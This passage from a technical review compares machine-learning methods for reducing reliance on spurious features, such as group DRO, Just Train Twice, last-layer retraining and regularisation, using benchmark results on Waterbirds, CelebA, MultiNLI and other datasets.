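For two of the three students, adding the categories to the loss without a teacher raised accuracy more than the teacher did. With the categories already in the loss, adding the teacher raised accuracy by only 2 to 5 points. Much of the teacher's benefit may therefore come from information about the rules rather than from the order of training. Distractors could still be the underlying problem, because a category label identifies the attribute that matters.

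Six other methods of choosing or weighting training examples scored between 57.2% and 67.7% on PGM, all below the student alone. One favours examples with a small loss and another those with a large loss, so neither uses the categories. A fairer test would compare the teacher with varying the categories at random or by a simple schedule. Testing the teacher on a version of PGM without distractors would address the reviewer's point more directly.

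On RAVEN, adding the categories to the loss lowered the student's accuracy from 72.9% to 59.4%, so category labels do not always help. Focal loss, a standard method that gives more weight to hard examples, raised accuracy to 75.6% without a teacher, which is half of the teacher's gain.

RAVEN is also a poor test of whether a network can ignore distractors, because its answer options reveal much of the solution, as Say Eren and colleagues point out. This can happen when a program makes each wrong option by changing one attribute of the right one. Suppose the right option is a large black square and the wrong ones are a small black square, a large white square and a large black circle. "Large", "black" and "square" are then each the most common value, so a network can find the answer without using the matrix. Zheng and colleagues do not report how their student performs when given only the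 options, and the teacher may have helped it exploit this flaw.

A teacher is not necessary for high accuracy on PGM either, since Jahrens and Martinetz reached 98.0% without one.

### Giving the minority group more weight

Methods for spurious features usually try to strengthen the counter-evidence already in the data. *Group distributionally robust optimisation*, or group DRO, replaces the average loss with

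loss = the highest average loss in any group.

Training then concentrates on the group on which the network currently performs worst. The logistic model of a spurious feature suggests why this should work. If the minority and majority groups count equally, the minority share *λ* is effectively one half, and the spurious feature's contribution to the output, ln((1 − *λ*)/*λ*), settles at zero.

Group DRO requires a group label for every training example, so someone has to identify the spurious feature and record it throughout the dataset. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, avoid this by training two networks. They train the first briefly in the ordinary way and collect the training examples it gets wrong. They then train the second on data in which those examples are repeated many times. If the first network relies on a spurious feature, its errors should include most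 of the minority group.

The comparison used two image datasets and two text datasets. In MultiNLI, a network classifies how two sentences are related, and words such as "never" are a spurious sign of contradiction. In CivilComments, it classifies comments as toxic or not, and mentions of groups such as Muslims or women are the spurious feature. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
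|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 72.6% | 47.2% | 67.9% | 57.4% |
| Just Train Twice | 86.7% | 81.1% | 72.6% | 69.3% |
| Group DRO | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 69.9% |

The comparison is fair in one important respect, because Liu and colleagues tuned all three methods for worst-group accuracy on validation data with group labels. The improvements came with some loss of average accuracy, which on CelebA fell from 95.6% to 92.9% with group DRO and to 88.0% with Just Train Twice.

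Liu and colleagues also tested why their method works by replacing each example in the Waterbirds error set with a random example from the same group. Worst-group accuracy fell only from 86.7% to 86.0%, so the benefit comes from which groups receive more weight, not from the particular images that were misclassified.

More than half of the repeated images, however, were not counter-evidence, because their backgrounds pointed to the right answer. Waterbirds on land made up 1.2% of the training data and 19.1% of the errors. Based on the group sizes and rates that Liu and colleagues report, landbirds on water made up about 27% of the errors and waterbirds on water about 53%. The waterbirds on water probably entered the error set because waterbirds of any kind are rare in the data. When the researchers left them out, worst-group accuracy fell to 80.7%, so part of the improvement seems to come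 from correcting the imbalance between the two classes. On CivilComments, balancing the labels alone did about as well as group DRO.

The method also depends on the first network learning the spurious feature before it learns the true pattern or memorises the exceptions. LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that this order occurs in their XOR model when the minority group is very small. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was high when the first network trained for 40 to 60 passes through the data and lower when it trained for far fewer or far more. *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (2022) warns that the first network can memorise its training data, which leaves few errors to identify the minority group.

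Just Train Twice still needs some group labels for tuning. When Liu and colleagues tuned it for average accuracy, its worst-group accuracy fell to 62.5% on Waterbirds and 40.6% on CelebA. A small labelled set can be enough, since the method reached 86.9% on Waterbirds with 119 validation images, but it reached only 76.0% with half as many.

### Why extra weight can increase the risk of chance matches

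Counting a few examples many times makes the training set behave like a smaller one. A standard formula for the effective number of examples is

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights).

The following estimate is this report's own, not a published result. Waterbirds has 4,795 training images, and the error set contained about 260. If each image in the error set counts 50 times (a figure invented for this example), the effective number of examples falls to about 470, which would make chance correlations roughly three times as large as with equal weighting. The network could then fit accidental details of a few dozen waterbirds on land instead of learning what waterbirds look like.

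This is consistent with the results of Sagawa and colleagues, whose largest networks fitted a reweighted minority group perfectly and still failed on new examples from it. Nguyen (2022) also notes in *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits* that group DRO can overfit small groups and needs strong regularisation. Extra weight therefore suits spurious features with enough varied exceptions, but it is a poor remedy for chance matches, which need more independent examples or fewer candidate features.

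### Retraining only the last layer

The last layer of a classifier computes its output as a weighted sum of the features that earlier layers built. *Deep feature reweighting* keeps those earlier layers, discards the last one and trains a new one on held-out data with equal numbers of examples from every group. It needs group labels only for the held-out data and takes far less computation than retraining the whole network.

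If retraining only the last layer works, the earlier layers must already contain usable features of the true pattern, because the new layer can only reweight what they supply. Success therefore supports the view that networks often learn both the true and the spurious features but rely too heavily on the spurious ones. In the standard tests, though, the networks were first trained on large collections of images or text, so the features that distinguish birds, for example, may come from that earlier training rather than from the data with the spurious feature.

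Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, investigated why the method had seemed to work even when the held-out data were as unbalanced as the training data. They first suspected that, on the training data, a network's features for each class cluster around an average that the majority group dominates, while on new data they stay more spread out. They found little sign of such clustering within the usual length of training.

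They then varied the balance of both datasets while keeping the amount of data fixed. The minority group ranged from 5% to 100% of the size of the majority group. Retraining the last layer substantially improved worst-group accuracy only when the held-out data were better balanced than the training data. The apparent exceptions involved hidden forms of balancing. One variant weights each held-out example in proportion to e^(−*γp*), where *p* is the probability the original network gave to the right label. If *γ* is 5, an example with *p* = 0.05 counts about 90 times as much as one with *p* = 0.95. Like Just Train Twice, this emphasises examples that the network gets wrong.

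The method did improve results, but the original explanation for its success was therefore mistaken. The better-supported explanation is again that the method supplied counter-evidence. Equally sized groups are not always best, however, since worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI fell as the groups approached equal size.

Last-layer retraining should fail when the earlier layers lack the true pattern. In LaBonte and Muthukumar's XOR model, a strong spurious feature keeps the hidden units' response to XOR very small, which leaves a new last layer little to use. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) found that shallow layers contribute most to encoding spurious features, while deep layers contribute most to the loss of relevant ones. These contributions varied with the dataset and the network, so always retraining the same layer is unlikely to be best.

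### Removing features and penalising weights

A developer can instead try to identify pure distractors and remove them before training. Cherepanova and colleagues tested several ways of doing this on their 12 tables of real data. Each method ranked all the columns, and they then trained a plain network on as many top-ranked columns as the original table had.

When three quarters of the columns were random noise, selecting a subset of columns often undid much of the harm. On the Gesture dataset, the network scored 41.7% with every column and 61.0% with the columns that a random forest ranked highest. Since the selection method used only the training data and added no examples, the improvement is good evidence that the irrelevant columns had impaired learning. But the test gave the selection methods an advantage by supplying the number of columns to keep, which a developer with a real table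 doesn't know.

Selecting columns was much riskier when the extra columns contained information. Cherepanova and colleagues added products of pairs of original columns until these made up three quarters of the table. On the Covertype dataset, the network then reached 96.9% accuracy with every column, but only 48.8% with columns selected by a simple statistical test that scores each column separately. Such a test can also discard both switches in the staircase-lamp rule.

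The researchers' own method, Deep Lasso, trains a network with a penalty on how strongly its loss responds to each column. It had the best average rank when the extra columns were noisy copies or products of real ones. With purely random columns, simpler methods did about as well.

None of these methods can identify a spurious feature by its usefulness in training, because the feature predicts the label there. A sparsity penalty may even favour it. Suppose the label is the sum of two true features, *u*₁ + *u*₂, and a spurious feature *s* equals that sum throughout training. The three rules in the table then fit the training data equally well but have different penalties.

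| Rule | L1 penalty | L2 penalty |
|---|---|---|
| *u*₁ + *u*₂ | 2 | 2 |
| *s* | 1 | 1 |
| ⅓*u*₁ + ⅓*u*₂ + ⅔*s* | 1.33 | 0.67 |

L1 regularization selects only the spurious feature, while L2 favors the mixture. This reverses L1's advantage in Ng's experiments with pure distractors, where relying on few features helped.

Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo (2025), in *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?*, found the same pattern in artificial data. When the spurious feature was correlated with true features that nobody had identified in advance, L1 put all of the penalised weight on it, while L2 divided the weight. When the spurious feature was correlated only with features already known to be relevant, which the researchers exempted from the penalty, both penalties worked in a linear model but still failed in a neural network.

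One other penalty worked in all three linear tests. It penalises each feature in inverse proportion to its estimated causal effect. Hong and colleagues set that effect to 0.001 for the spurious feature and 1 for the others, so the spurious feature's penalty was a thousand times as large. The result shows how useful it is to know which feature is spurious, but it doesn't help a developer who hasn't found that feature yet.

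### When the spurious feature is unknown

Some methods try to infer the groups from the network's behaviour. GEORGE clusters the examples by the network's internal features, and ExMap clusters them by which parts of each image most influence the output. In *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026) introduced neural classification trees, which send misclassified training examples of each class to a separate "hard" branch and then train that branch as well. They compared these methods with ones that use group labels. Their coloured-digit test has five classes, each with its own colour in 99.5% of training images. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

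| Method | Group labels used | Waterbirds | CelebA | Coloured digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | none | 63.3% | 40.3% | 0.0% |
| GEORGE | none | 76.2% | 53.7% | 76.4% |
| ExMap | none | 92.5% | 84.4% | not tested |
| Neural classification trees | none | 88.0% | 86.1% | 72.9% |
| Just Train Twice | validation | 86.7% | 81.1% | 74.5% |
| Deep feature reweighting | validation | 92.1% | 86.9% | not tested |
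| Group DRO | training and validation | 90.7% | 89.3% | 78.5% |

Many of these figures come from earlier papers with different tuning, so small differences mean little. The coloured digits give the clearest evidence about the cause. Only about 270 of the 54,000 training images contradict the colour rule, and ordinary training made almost no use of them. Several methods reached over 70% on the worst group using the same images, so the data contained enough counterexamples to learn the digits' shapes.

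Methods that infer groups from errors rely on the minority group being hard to classify. On Waterbirds, the branch for hard examples received 82.2% of the landbirds on water. ISIC is a collection of skin-lesion photographs in which coloured patches appear mostly beside benign lesions. On that dataset, the same branch received only 47.3% of the benign lesions without patches.

None of the methods helped much on ISIC. On images without patches, ordinary training and deep feature reweighting both scored an AUC of 0.922, neural classification trees scored 0.924, and Just Train Twice scored only 0.862. Garg and colleagues describe ISIC as having only three natural groups, which implies that it has few or no malignant lesions with patches. If so, the data contain almost no counterexamples to the rule that a patch means a benign lesion, and these methods have little to amplify.

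### When there are several spurious features

Group labels become impractical as the number of spurious features grows. Two classes and ten binary spurious features form 2,048 groups, so a training set the size of Waterbirds would average about two images per group, and many groups would be empty. Merging groups makes them large enough to train on, but the network may then fail on a combination of class and features that no longer has its own group.

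*Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (2025) acknowledges that correcting one feature at a time can leave the network relying more on the others. *MiMu* (2025) trained networks on images in which the background, a watermark, or both predicted the label. Networks relied strongly on the background and weakly on the watermark. With both present, accuracy was between the results for each feature alone, because the watermark took over some of the background's influence.

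Newer methods therefore look for several features at once or don't need the features to be named in advance. *ShortcutProbe* (2025) trains a small detector to identify multiple features that a network may be using as shortcuts, then retrains the last layer to rely on them less. *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (2025) uses no group labels and reports results competitive with those of deep feature reweighting, and better ones on MultiNLI. These scores still measure performance on groups the test's designers defined, so they can miss a shortcut nobody thought to test for.

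If a spurious feature has no exceptions in the training data, reweighting cannot help, because there are no exceptions to give more weight to. Someone has to collect or create them, though a small number may be enough. In the CoinRun experiments, placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the agent's tendency to run past it.
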